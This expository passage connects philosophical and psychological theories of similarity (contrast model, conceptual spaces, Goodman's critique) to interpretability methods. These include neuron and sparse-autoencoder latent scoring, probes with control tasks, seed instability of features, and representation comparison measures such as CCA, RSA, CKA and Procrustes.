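Because the weights depend on the context, they can model the airport example. Suppose bag A differs from bag B by 1 unit in colour and 4 in heaviness, and from bag C by 4 in colour and 1 in heaviness. An onlooker for whom colour counts three times as much as heaviness gets a distance of 3 × 1 + 4 = 7 from A to B and 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 from A to C. A pilot for whom heaviness counts three times as much as colour gets 13 and 7. So A is more like B for the onlooker and more like C for the pilot.

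With fixed weights, this distance still obeys all three axioms. It can accommodate Tversky's cases only if the weights change between comparisons, with geography weighted most heavily for Jamaica and Cuba, and politics for Cuba and Russia. The weights would also have to differ between comparing North Korea to China and comparing China to North Korea. *Progress and current challenges with the quantum similarity model* describes another geometric solution that represents a concept as a whole subspace instead of a point. Better-known concepts get more dimensions, and the asymmetry follows from the order in which the model projects onto the two subspaces. Asymmetry therefore rules out treating similarity as a plain distance between points, but it doesn't rule out every geometric account.

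Gärdenfors also uses the geometry to say which properties are natural. He proposes that a natural property occupies a convex region, so if two points belong to it, everything between them does too. If two shades are both red, for example, any shade between them should also be red. Hernández Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, explains that this criterion covers properties within one domain, the kind that adjectives typically express. A concept such as BIRD combines regions from several domains, along with weights for the domains and information about how the regions correlate.

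Convex regions fit the finding that people regard some members of a category, such as robins among birds, as more typical than others. If we choose a typical example, or prototype, for each category and assign every point to the nearest prototype by ordinary (Euclidean) distance, the resulting regions are convex. For example, if the prototypes are at 2 and 8 on a line, the boundary between their regions is at 5.

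The best evidence for convexity comes from perception. Gärdenfors cites a study of American vowels in which the examples of each vowel formed a convex region when plotted by two of their characteristic frequencies. He concedes that the space underlying a category such as "bird" is harder to describe.

### Respects that emerge during the comparison

Both theories are easiest to apply if the features are fixed before the comparison begins. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) found that the comparison itself can help determine those features.

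In their first experiment, 24 students saw pairs of drawings and listed what the two had in common and how they differed. Some drawings were ambiguous, such as a comb that had either three or four prongs, depending on whether the last bump counted as a prong. Some students saw it beside a figure with three clear prongs and others beside a figure with four. They tended to read the ambiguous drawing in the way that matched the figure beside it. For each set of drawings, an average of 15.75 descriptions fitted the matching reading and 4.86 fitted the other. The students did this even when listing differences, so they weren't doing it just because they had been asked for similarities. When the drawings had no ambiguous features, students instead mostly mentioned features that the other drawing lacked.

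In the second experiment, which used words, Medin and colleagues asked 36 students questions such as "How similar are dogs to cows?" and had them list the shared properties. Half of the students got each pair in the opposite order. Students were more likely to mention that both animals live on farms when cows came second than when dogs did. Two judges then decided which word in the pair each property fitted better. Where they agreed, 368 properties fitted the second word better and 312 the first. This imbalance is small, and the instructions had told students to consider the second word, but a follow-up without that instruction found an imbalance in the same direction.

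Students in this experiment rated China's similarity to Korea at 12.21 out of 20 and Korea's similarity to China at 11.35. This is the opposite of the direction Tversky found in the standard example of asymmetry, but Medin and colleagues didn't test the difference, so it may be noise.

For the third experiment, 63 students rated pairs of words from 1 to 9. They saw some pairs alone and others in threes, with one word to compare with both of the others. The effect was large enough to reverse some rankings:

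| Pair | Seen alone | Seen together |
|---|---|---|
| Sunrise and sunset | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Sunrise and sunbeam | 5.2 | 5.7 |

Medin and colleagues think that people who see only "sunrise" and "sunset" notice that they are opposites, and that adding "sunbeam" draws attention to what they share. Across eight such sets, the average rating for opposites rose from 4.5 to 5.5, while the average for the other pairs rose only from 5.0 to 5.3. The order of the ratings reversed completely in only two sets. The researchers also expected a third word to lower ratings for metaphorical pairs such as skin and bark, but the average hardly changed. The experiment therefore supports their detailed predictions less well than the general idea that context affects the respects in which people compare things.

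Their explanation is that people align the two things before weighing their features, a step missing from models that only add up features. If one person wears a striped shirt and another wears striped trousers, it isn't obvious that the stripes should count as a match, because they belong to different garments. Gentner and Medina describe alignment as a search for consistent pairings, in which each part of one thing corresponds to at most one part of the other and related parts correspond to related parts.

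Alignment also gives a partial answer to Goodman's dilemma. "X is similar to Y" can be informative without a stated respect if listeners can work out the respects from X and Y. The word "similar" isn't superfluous either, because it can suggest that X and Y share further properties that nobody has named yet.

### Whether this answers Goodman

Defenders of similarity have argued that the contrast model and conceptual spaces answer Goodman's criticism, because both define similarity precisely and allow it to vary with context. If the comparison itself changes the context, as the experiments by Medin and colleagues suggest, we can use different features and weights for each comparison. Only some properties count in any given context, so the tie in the ugly duckling theorem doesn't arise.

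This is a good answer to the claim that similarity is too vague for science. But it refutes less than it seems to, because Goodman had already said that similarity is perfectly definite once the context is fixed. Letting the weights vary is also risky, because a researcher who can choose new ones after seeing each judgement can make the model fit any result without explaining it. Tversky reduced this risk by having separate groups judge which countries were prominent, sort countries into pairs or list features. He then used their answers to predict other people's ratings.

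Such evidence can show which features people use, but not which ones a comparison should include. Tversky treats the list of features as the product of an earlier process of "extraction and compilation", which his model doesn't describe. He also notes that any test of his axioms assumes some interpretation of the features, so a failed prediction could mean the axioms are wrong or the researcher listed the wrong features.

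Conceptual spaces may seem to do better because convexity excludes some artificial properties. Gärdenfors points out that "grue" doesn't occupy a convex region of the ordinary space. But this depends on the dimensions. Take the robin, penguin, bat and trout, and the artificial property G from earlier, "flies if and only if it has feathers", which is true of the robin and the trout. If the axes are flying and feathers, the four animals sit at the corners of a square:

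| Animal | Flying, feathers | Flying, G |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Penguin | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Bat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Trout | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

Which properties convexity picks out as natural depends on the choice of axes. With the first pair of axes, the two feathered animals share a side of the square, while the two animals with G are at opposite corners. Any convex region containing both animals with G includes the centre of the square, and so does any convex region containing both animals without G. The regions therefore overlap, so G and its absence can't both be natural properties. With the second pair of axes, the animals with G share a side, and having feathers fails the test instead.

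Gärdenfors, like Quine, thinks that natural selection has made some dimensions innate. Children learn others, such as the difference between the volume of a liquid and its height in a glass, and science adds more, such as mass as distinct from weight. These origins give reasons, independent of the geometry, for preferring some dimensions to others. But even a simple quality such as pitch can have more than one structure. Goodman asked whether middle C is more like the C an octave higher or the D next to it. The D is closer in frequency, but Gärdenfors notes that a tone shares the most harmonics with its octave. He thinks the main obstacle to applying his theory is that the relevant dimensions are often unknown, since psychologists have identified them almost only for perception.

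## Matching single internal features to labelled concepts

To compare one feature with one labelled concept, a researcher collects some inputs, asks people to mark those to which the concept applies, and counts how often the feature is active on the marked inputs and inactive on the others. Nobody has to specify the dimensions along which two animals are alike, but someone still has to choose the inputs, and the score can change a lot with that choice.

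### Intersection over union and F1

The two usual scores are calculated from the same three counts. True positives (TP) are inputs where the feature is active and the concept applies. False positives (FP) are inputs where the feature is active but the concept doesn't apply, and false negatives (FN) are inputs where the concept applies but the feature is inactive. For F and BIRD, the robin and the eagle are true positives, the bat is a false positive and the penguin is a false negative.

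Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN) = 2/4 = 0.50

The F1 score combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the feature's active inputs to which the concept applies, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of the concept's inputs on which the feature is active, TP / (TP + FN). Both are 2/3 here. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

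F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

F1 also equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two scores always rank features in the same order.

IoU and F1 both ignore inputs where the feature is inactive and the concept doesn't apply. This is useful because most concepts are rare. If we added 94 fish to the six animals and F stayed inactive on all of them, its accuracy would rise from 4 out of 6 to 98 out of 100, but its IoU and F1 wouldn't change.

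Other changes to the sample do affect them:

| Sample | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All six animals | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Without the penguin and the bat | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All six, plus ten typical birds on which F is active | 0.86 | 0.92 |

F is the same feature in every row. It looks perfect when the two animals that expose its error are left out, and nearly perfect when ten sparrows and thrushes outnumber them.

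In the discussion of the ugly duckling theorem, IoU compared animals by the properties they share and gave every pair a similarity of one third. Here it compares two properties by the animals that have them. Every animal counts equally, so adding ten typical birds has the same effect as giving typical birds more weight.

### Concepts with the same labels

Without the penguin and the bat, BIRD and FLIES have identical labels, as WOLF and SNOW did when every wolf stood on snow. F's perfect score therefore supports the names "bird" and "flying animal" equally. No other statistic can distinguish the two names, because it would be computed from the same labels.

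Putting the penguin back separates the two concepts in this case. Other pairs are harder to separate. In ordinary wildlife photographs, every bird has feathers and no other animal does, so BIRD and HAS FEATHERS would have the same labels however many photographs were used. Separating them would require finding or making an unusual case, such as a plucked chicken. If two concepts apply to the same things in every possible case, as having three sides and having three angles do, no labelled example can separate them.

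### Network Dissection

David Bau and colleagues made overlap scores a standard way to name neurons in *Network Dissection* (2017). They studied convolutional networks, in which each unit repeats the same calculation at every position in an image and so produces a map of where it is active. They used Broden, a collection of images in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel. They enlarged each unit's map to the image's size, kept only the strongest activations, and computed the IoU between those pixels and the pixels outlined for each concept. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if its IoU was above 0.04.

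That threshold is very low. If a unit highlights the same number of pixels as people outlined, an IoU of 0.04 means only about 8% of the highlighted pixels fall inside the outlines. A higher threshold would have produced fewer detectors, so the number of "interpretable" units in a network depends partly on the threshold the researcher chooses.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out that the method can find only concepts in Broden's vocabulary and considers only individual neurons. They also object that it equates matching a labelled concept with being understandable to people.

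### Probes and selectivity

A concept may lie along a direction that doesn't belong to any one neuron. A probe is a small classifier that uses labels to look for such a direction. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(concept applies) = σ(w·x + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on activations that weren't used in training.

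A linear probe's accuracy on its training examples is very little evidence of whether the layer represents the concept, because a flat boundary in a space with many dimensions can separate a few points in almost any way. Given the activations for six animals in a layer of 512 neurons, a linear probe can almost always fit all 64 sets from the ugly duckling theorem. It would fit the set of robin, whale and trout as perfectly as BIRD.

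New test examples expose that kind of overfitting, but a strong probe can still mislead, because a probe with several layers can compute a concept that the model never represented. Suppose the activations record only which animal a text is about. A large enough probe could memorise which of those animals are birds and then score very well on new texts about the same animals, even if the model doesn't represent birds as a category.

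John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied properties of words, such as part of speech. For a control task, they gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. The model can't have learned these labels, since they didn't exist when it was trained, so a probe can do well only by memorising which word has which label. They defined:

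selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

To apply this to BIRD, we could toss a coin for each species and train a second probe to predict the result. Suppose a probe with several layers gets 97% on BIRD and 92% on the coin tosses, while a linear probe gets 95% and 65%. The linear probe is less accurate but has a selectivity of 30 points, compared with 5 for the other, so its accuracy on BIRD is better evidence about the model.

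Comparing probes by selectivity as well as accuracy can change a conclusion. Hewitt and Liang compared two layers of ELMo, an early language model. Probes on the first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately, but probes on the second layer were substantially more selective, so it is unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

However, selectivity guards only against memorisation. A linear probe that had learned flight instead of BIRD would still be selective, because it would do well on most birds and badly on the random labels, but it would misclassify penguins. A good probe also does not show that the model itself uses the information. Testing that requires interventions on the activations.

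### Scoring latents against annotations

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder finds its directions without labels, so researchers can use labels to test those directions independently. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They used bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as a striped breast, and everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object. Their autoencoders had between 128 and 4,096 latents.

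They first matched each attribute to the single latent with the highest F1, counting a latent as active whenever its strength was above zero. This works badly if the autoencoder has divided an attribute among several latents, so they also built coalitions, small groups of latents that count as active when at least one member is.

Choosing the members one at a time by F1 can go wrong. In the example of the six animals, suppose an autoencoder has three latents:

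| Latent | Active on | F1 with BIRD | F0.5 with BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | robin, eagle | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| M | robin, eagle, penguin, bat | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| N | penguin | 0.50 | 0.71 |

M has the highest F1. But a coalition that starts with M can never become perfect, because adding members can't remove the bat. It is better to start with a latent that misses some birds than with one that includes other animals. Klotz and colleagues got their best matches on the whole with F0.5, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight:

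F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

This selects L first. The procedure then sets aside the robin and the eagle, which L already covers, and selects N, the latent that best matches the remaining birds. Together, L and N match BIRD exactly. The procedure stops when adding another latent no longer improves F1 or when the coalition reaches its maximum size, which was three in the main experiments.

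The coalitions that Klotz and colleagues propose join latents with "or", so they can't express a concept that requires two latents to be active together. Their motivating example is a striped belly, which an autoencoder might divide into one latent for stripes and one for bellies. A coalition of those two latents would also be active on a plain belly or a striped wing.

Combining latents also makes accidental matches more likely, as does having more latents to choose from. Even an untrained autoencoder with random weights matched the labels better as it grew larger. To correct for this, Klotz and colleagues subtracted the untrained autoencoder's score from the trained one's.

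### Changing one attribute at a time

Better matching can't separate concepts that have the same labels, so Klotz and colleagues created the unusual cases. They used an image generator to change one attribute of a photographed bird, such as adding spots to a plain breast, while keeping the bird, pose and background the same. In the everyday scenes, they removed one kind of object. After checking the results, they had 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes.

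A coalition that tracks spots should switch on when the spots appear, and one that tracks a plain breast should switch off. For each attribute, Klotz and colleagues subtracted the share of pairs in which its coalition switched off from the share in which it switched on. Their score is the result for the added attribute minus the result for the removed one. Suppose that in 100 pairs, the coalition for spots switches on 50 times and off 10 times, which gives 0.40. The coalition for a plain breast switches on 5 times and off 35 times, which gives −0.30. The score is 0.40 − (−0.30) = 0.70, out of a possible 2.

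This score fell to nearly zero for untrained autoencoders, and the match with labels also clearly dropped. But an existing measure of how similar a latent's images are to each other hardly changed, so it can't be measuring anything the autoencoder learned.

Coalitions matched the labels better than single latents did for every type of autoencoder. On the bird attributes, though, they scored well below linear probes trained on the same activations. The activations therefore contain information about these attributes that the autoencoders don't isolate in a few latents.

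Autoencoders that matched the labels well did not always respond well to the edits. For one common type of autoencoder trained on CLIP's activations of the bird pictures, the match kept improving up to 2,048 latents, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend autoencoders of moderate size, although the decline was milder with DINOv2. Across all the autoencoders, the two scores were positively correlated on the bird pictures, but on the scenes their correlation was close to zero for coalitions and negative for single latents.

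Some individual failures look like the confusion of BIRD with flight. The latent that best matched "sports ball" seems to track tennis, since it was most active on four tennis pictures, one of which had no ball. One coalition matched orange upper parts but was also active on birds with orange bellies. In other cases the labels were wrong, as when a bird with a clearly striped breast lacked the label for stripes.

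The edits have errors too. When the researchers rechecked a sample of bird pairs that had passed their automatic filter, they rejected about 11%. For attributes that an edit was supposed to leave alone, the coalitions still switched on or off 21% of the time in the bird pictures and 12% in the scenes. The researchers consider these rates low, but 21% is high for unintended changes.

### Can people predict where a feature will be active?

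All these tests need a list of concepts in advance, so they can miss a latent that tracks something people would recognise at once but nobody thought to label. Colin, Oliver and Serre avoided the need for a list in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* by asking people to predict where a latent would be active.

Each participant saw an artificial image designed to excite the latent, along with real images on which it was highly active and heatmaps showing where. The participant then clicked where they expected the latent to be active in a new image. The score depends on how the activation at that point ranks among all the pixels, adjusted so that a point with average activation scores 50%. For example, if the average activation is higher than the activation at 70% of the pixels, and the activation at the chosen point is higher than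 at 94% of them, the click is four fifths of the way from average to the top and scores 90%.

Earlier experiments instead asked people which of two new images would excite a unit. Colin and colleagues showed that people can answer this by elimination. They replaced the most exciting example images with ones from the middle of the range, from which people can learn almost nothing about the unit. Participants would be expected to be right half the time, but they were right 60% of the time for one model and 54% for another. Subtracting these baselines reversed the ranking of the two models.

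The clicking experiment covered six models, and the analysis included 228 participants. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on labelled images, DINOv2 and DINOv3 on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text. The researchers compared the click scores with how well each model's choices matched people's when picking the odd one out of three images. The coarse version of this task used images of different kinds of things, while the fine version used images that looked much alike. Random guessing would score 33% on either version.

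| Model | Click score | Coarse agreement | Fine agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3% | 47.5% | 85.2% |
| ViT-B | 86% | 50.6% | 83.9% |
| DINOv2 | 71% | 41.9% | 86.8% |
| DINOv3 | 80% | 43.3% | 87.8% |
| CLIP | 79.7% | 50.7% | 83.5% |
| SigLIP | 71.4% | 40.8% | 85.1% |

People predicted the latents better in models with higher coarse agreement (r = 0.84, p = 0.04). Fine agreement had no significant relationship with the click scores (r = −0.41, p = 0.42). Colin and colleagues conclude that a model's features are easier to understand if it groups things into the same broad categories as people do.

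Six models are very few for such a conclusion. The correlation drops to 0.60 if we use the models' ranks on each measure, which isn't significant with six models. When the researchers used a second set of coarse judgements, the correlation was 0.71 instead of 0.84, which wasn't significant either. The click scores were more closely related to how concentrated a latent's activity was within the image (0.91). This makes sense, since it is easier to point to a beak than to a general atmosphere.

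The result for fine agreement is also uncertain, because the six models all scored between 83.5% and 87.8%, leaving little variation to correlate with anything. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, compared DINOv2 with a version that other researchers had trained further on the fine judgements. The extra training raised fine agreement from 86.8% to 95.5% and the click score from 71.2% to 86.8%. So training on fine judgements can make features easier to predict, even if fine agreement doesn't explain the differences among existing models. The training also concentrated the latents' activity, which may be the real reason for the improvement, and it reduced image classification accuracy from 84% to 77%.

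A high click score doesn't mean that a latent matches the intended concept. After seeing a few pictures, people could understand F well enough to predict it perfectly by looking for flying animals, but F still wouldn't match BIRD. People can also be confident that they understand a latent when they don't. When participants in the longer study described latents in their own words, they were most confident about those from DINOv2, the model with the lowest click score.

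### The list of features depends on how it was made

The same model can yield different lists of autoencoder latents, but so far we have taken the list as given and asked which latents match a concept.

Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired the latents one to one to maximize the average similarity within pairs. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

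An autoencoder uses one direction to compute a latent's strength and another to rebuild the activation, so Paulo and Belrose paired latents twice, once using each direction. They called a latent shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. This standard is generous, allowing an angle of about 45 degrees, yet the two autoencoders shared only 42% of their latents. The figure was 30% for autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B. Across autoencoders trained with nine different seeds, an average of about 35% of each one's latents still appeared in none of the others.

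The unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but many were clear. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its match in the other autoencoder pointed in an almost unrelated direction. A researcher who trains one autoencoder and finds no latent for BIRD therefore can't conclude that the model lacks a BIRD feature, because another seed might have produced such a latent.

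The number of latents also matters, because a broad latent often splits into several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders of different sizes by moving latents from a larger one into a smaller one. Some latents improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction by adding information it had been missing. Others repeated information it already had, and made the reconstruction worse unless they replaced existing latents.

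Larger autoencoders also merge features. Leask and colleagues describe a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, whereas a larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

Training can favour the second list even though it contains no new information. Suppose blue and square have perpendicular directions and each has a strength of 1. With separate latents, the strengths add up to 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions can produce the same activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.4. The standard penalty increases with the sum of the strengths, so it is lower for the combined latent.

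To see if this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions a first one had learned from GPT-2, a small language model. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the breakdown is incomplete.

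The choice of list can change which things seem alike, as it did with feathers and the artificial property G. If we compare objects by their active latents, a blue square and a blue circle share one latent out of three in the small autoencoder and none in the larger one.

### Absorption

A related problem, absorption, can cause a latent that otherwise matches its concept to stay inactive on some examples of it. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a latent for words that start with L, which may not activate on "lion" because a separate latent for "lion" does. The lion latent's direction can include the first-letter information, so the autoencoder can represent the word without activating both.

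A latent can score low on a concept even when the model represents that concept. For example, suppose a latent is active on every bird except penguins, which lowers its recall for BIRD. The model may still represent penguins as birds, because the autoencoder may have a separate penguin latent whose direction already includes being a bird. The model's activations for penguins would then contain the same information about being a bird as its activations for robins. A linear probe trained on the model's activations could help check this.

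### Sets of active latents

Single latents may be unreliable, so *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tests whether the whole set of latents active on an input is a better guide. It measures the similarity of two words as the IoU of their sets of active latents, then compares the results with human ratings of how typical an item is of its category. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, so the set for "robin" should overlap more with the set for "bird" than the set for "penguin" does. In most categories, the correlation was close to zero. The sets were also no better than the raw activations at sorting items into human categories.

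Bolik and colleagues then tested whether a noun's latents stay active when the phrase becomes more specific. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should add latents without removing those for the shovel. They took 200 nouns, put up to five adjectives in front of each and recorded the latents active on the noun itself. Typically, 20% to 60% of the original latents switched off, and more switched off as they added adjectives.

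Some of these losses have benign explanations. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so the model had represented the information before it disappeared from the activations under study. Most of those latents had also fallen just below the activation threshold rather than being strongly suppressed. Absorption could also explain some losses, for example if a latent for yellow tools replaced one for tools. But autoencoders designed to reduce absorption showed much the same pattern, so absorption is probably not the main cause.

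Whatever the cause, it weakens any score based on yes-or-no activity. A latent that matches SHOVEL on a test set of bare nouns may still be inactive on many mentions of shovels in ordinary text. The choice of test phrases matters here, as the choice of animals did for F.

### Latents that recur

The best reply to the evidence about seeds is that the latents that change may not matter much. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds. For each latent in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of the latents had a match in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% had a match in at most 5%.

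The stable latents contributed most to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of them and measured how much worse the reconstruction became, both as a copy of the activation and as a basis for the model's predictions. Removing unstable latents had a much smaller effect, even though they removed four times as many because these were active less often. The unstable latents also tended to track superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

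As a group, the unstable latents occupied much the same region of activation space in every autoencoder, but each autoencoder divided that region along different directions. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data containing 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 almost every time, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. In such a region, the latent that matches a concept may change from one autoencoder to another, although a probe could still find the concept there.

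Some evidence also suggests agreement between models. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Lan and colleagues that the spaces spanned by the latents are similar even across different language models. This agreement is between whole spaces, which must be compared over many items, and it doesn't imply that individual latents match.

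Stability is a useful check because latents can get plausible descriptions even when the model has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the resulting latents could still score highly, but hardly any of the latents recurred across seeds.

Researchers can also make the lists more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several autoencoders and used those that recurred most often as the starting point for a new one. After brief further training, the new autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. Others have tied the directions to typical examples in the data or forced the latents into a fixed order. Choosing a different type of autoencoder can also help. The standard type with a penalty on strengths had almost no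 unstable latents in this study but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

More training data makes latents more consistent between autoencoders, up to a point. Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on between 5 million and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. For one type of autoencoder, the share of closely matching latents rose from 2% to 29%. Yet the autoencoders trained on less data did about as well as the one trained on 500 million tokens at identifying a labelled concept with a single latent. Two autoencoders can therefore get similar scores on a concept while having mostly different latents. In the study by Gerasimov and colleagues, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

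Ghosh and colleagues also proved that with enough data, two autoencoders of the same design will learn the same latents. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that all the best solutions contain the same latents. The second assumption fails if several sets of directions describe a region equally well. The proof also does not show which design to use. An autoencoder with six latents for colours and shapes and one with nine for their combinations could each learn the same latents every time, but only the first would represent a blue square and a blue circle as having something in common.

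## Comparing whole representations: CCA, RSA, CKA and Procrustes

Comparing whole layers uses the activations directly, so there is no need to choose between lists of latents. But the units in two layers rarely match. One layer may have 512 neurons and another 768, and even if the layers are the same size, there is no reason for the seventh neuron in one network to correspond to the seventh in the other. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, point out that two such systems have no shared coordinates, so there is nothing to correlate.

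We can still compare the two systems if they have processed the same items. If both have processed a robin, a penguin and a bat, we can check in each system whether the robin is closer to the penguin or to the bat, and then compare the results. RSA and CKA work this way. They don't require matching neurons between the systems, and one of the systems could even be a table of human similarity ratings. CCA and Procrustes instead look for the best way to line up the two sets of coordinates.

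### How each measure works

Let X and Y be the two representations, each with one row per item and one column per unit, and with the items in the same order. We first subtract each column's mean so that the items are centred on zero.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for properties that both systems contain. It chooses one set of weights for the units of X and another for the units of Y, so that the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible across the items. This gives the first correlation, ρ₁. It then finds a second pair of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier sum from its own system, and continues until the narrower system has no dimensions left. A common summary is the average:

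CCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₘ) / m

Here m is the number of units in the narrower system.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every pair of items within each system and correlates the two lists of distances:

RSA(X, Y) = correlation of d(xᵢ, xⱼ) with d(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs i < j

Researchers can choose the distance measure and the type of correlation. Spearman's correlation, a common choice, uses only the ranks of the distances, so multiplying all of one system's distances by ten doesn't change the result.

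Centred kernel alignment (CKA), in its usual linear form, replaces distances with inner products (two items' coordinates multiplied entry by entry and added up). The tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ contain the inner products for all pairs of items, and linear CKA is the cosine between these two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. It also equals:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The size ‖M‖ of a matrix M is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The second formula is convenient because it compares every unit of one system with every unit of the other and still gives the same result as comparing the items.

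Orthogonal Procrustes rotates or reflects one set of points until it fits the other as closely as possible, and measures the remaining gap:

Procrustes(X, Y) = the smallest value of ‖XQ − Y‖ over all rotations and reflections Q

Procrustes gives a distance, so zero means a perfect fit. Both systems must have the same number of dimensions, so researchers must first bring them to a common size. Khaous and Wisniewski note that the definition doesn't specify which size to use.

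### Four animals in two systems

Suppose a system describes four of our animals by two coordinates, one for feathers and one for flying. A second system is the same except that it triples the first coordinate.

| Animal | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Penguin | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Bat | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Trout | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

CCA gives 1.00 because feathers and flying in one system each correlate perfectly with their counterparts in the other, and the factor of three doesn't affect correlation.

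For RSA, we need the distances between the animals:

| Pairs | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Robin and penguin; bat and trout | 1 | 1 |
| Robin and bat; penguin and trout | 1 | 3 |
| Robin and trout; penguin and bat | 1.41 | 3.16 |

The first system has four distances tied for shortest, whereas the second separates them into two groups. The Spearman correlation is 0.87.

For CKA, centring moves the coordinates in the first system to ½ or −½. The second system's feather coordinate becomes 1.5 or −1.5. XᵀX then has 1 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, YᵀY has 9 and 1, and YᵀX has 3 and 1:

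CKA = (3² + 1²) / (√(1² + 1²) × √(9² + 1²)) = 10 / 12.8 = 0.78

No rotation improves the fit between these two systems, so each animal stays one unit from its counterpart and the Procrustes distance is √4 = 2. If we first shrink both systems to an overall size of 1, the distance is 0.46.

A linear probe can read both properties perfectly from either system. For example, it can detect feathers by checking whether the first coordinate is above 0.5 in the first system, or above 1.5 in the second. But the robin's neighbours differ. In the first system, the penguin and the bat are tied as nearest, both at a distance of 1. In the second, the penguin is still at 1 but the bat is at 3, so the penguin alone is nearest.

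Whether the systems are alike therefore depends on what we want to know. A score of 1.00 is right if we only care which properties a later layer could extract, but it is misleading if we want to know how a learner would generalise from the robin to its closest neighbours, because the learner would favour the penguin in the second system and have no preference in the first.

### Choosing an invariance

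An invariance is a change that a measure ignores. The four measures have the following invariances:

| Measure | Moving all items together | Rotation or reflection | Rescaling all dimensions equally | Any invertible linear change, such as tripling one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | ignores | ignores | ignores | ignores |
| RSA (Euclidean, Spearman) | ignores | ignores | ignores | responds |
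| Linear CKA | ignores | ignores | ignores | responds |
| Procrustes | ignores | ignores | responds, unless we equalise sizes first | responds |

Choosing a row of this table means choosing which respects count when comparing two systems. Tripling the feather coordinate gives feathers more weight, as the pilot gives more weight to the heaviness of a bag. CCA is unaffected by such weights and depends only on which properties the systems contain. CKA and RSA also depend on how much each property contributes to the distances. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers should state this choice as part of their claim, since two studies that ignore different changes can be testing different hypotheses.

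CCA ignores only linear changes to a representation. Suppose a third system has coordinates for flying and for the artificial property G, "flies if and only if it has feathers". Like the first system, it distinguishes all four animals. But across those animals G is uncorrelated with both feathers and flying, so no weighted sum of the two produces it. The systems share only the flying coordinate, and both CCA and linear CKA between them are 0.50. CCA therefore favors properties that a linear probe can read. This is a choice about which similarities count, though there may be good reasons for it, since the next layer of a network starts with weighted sums.

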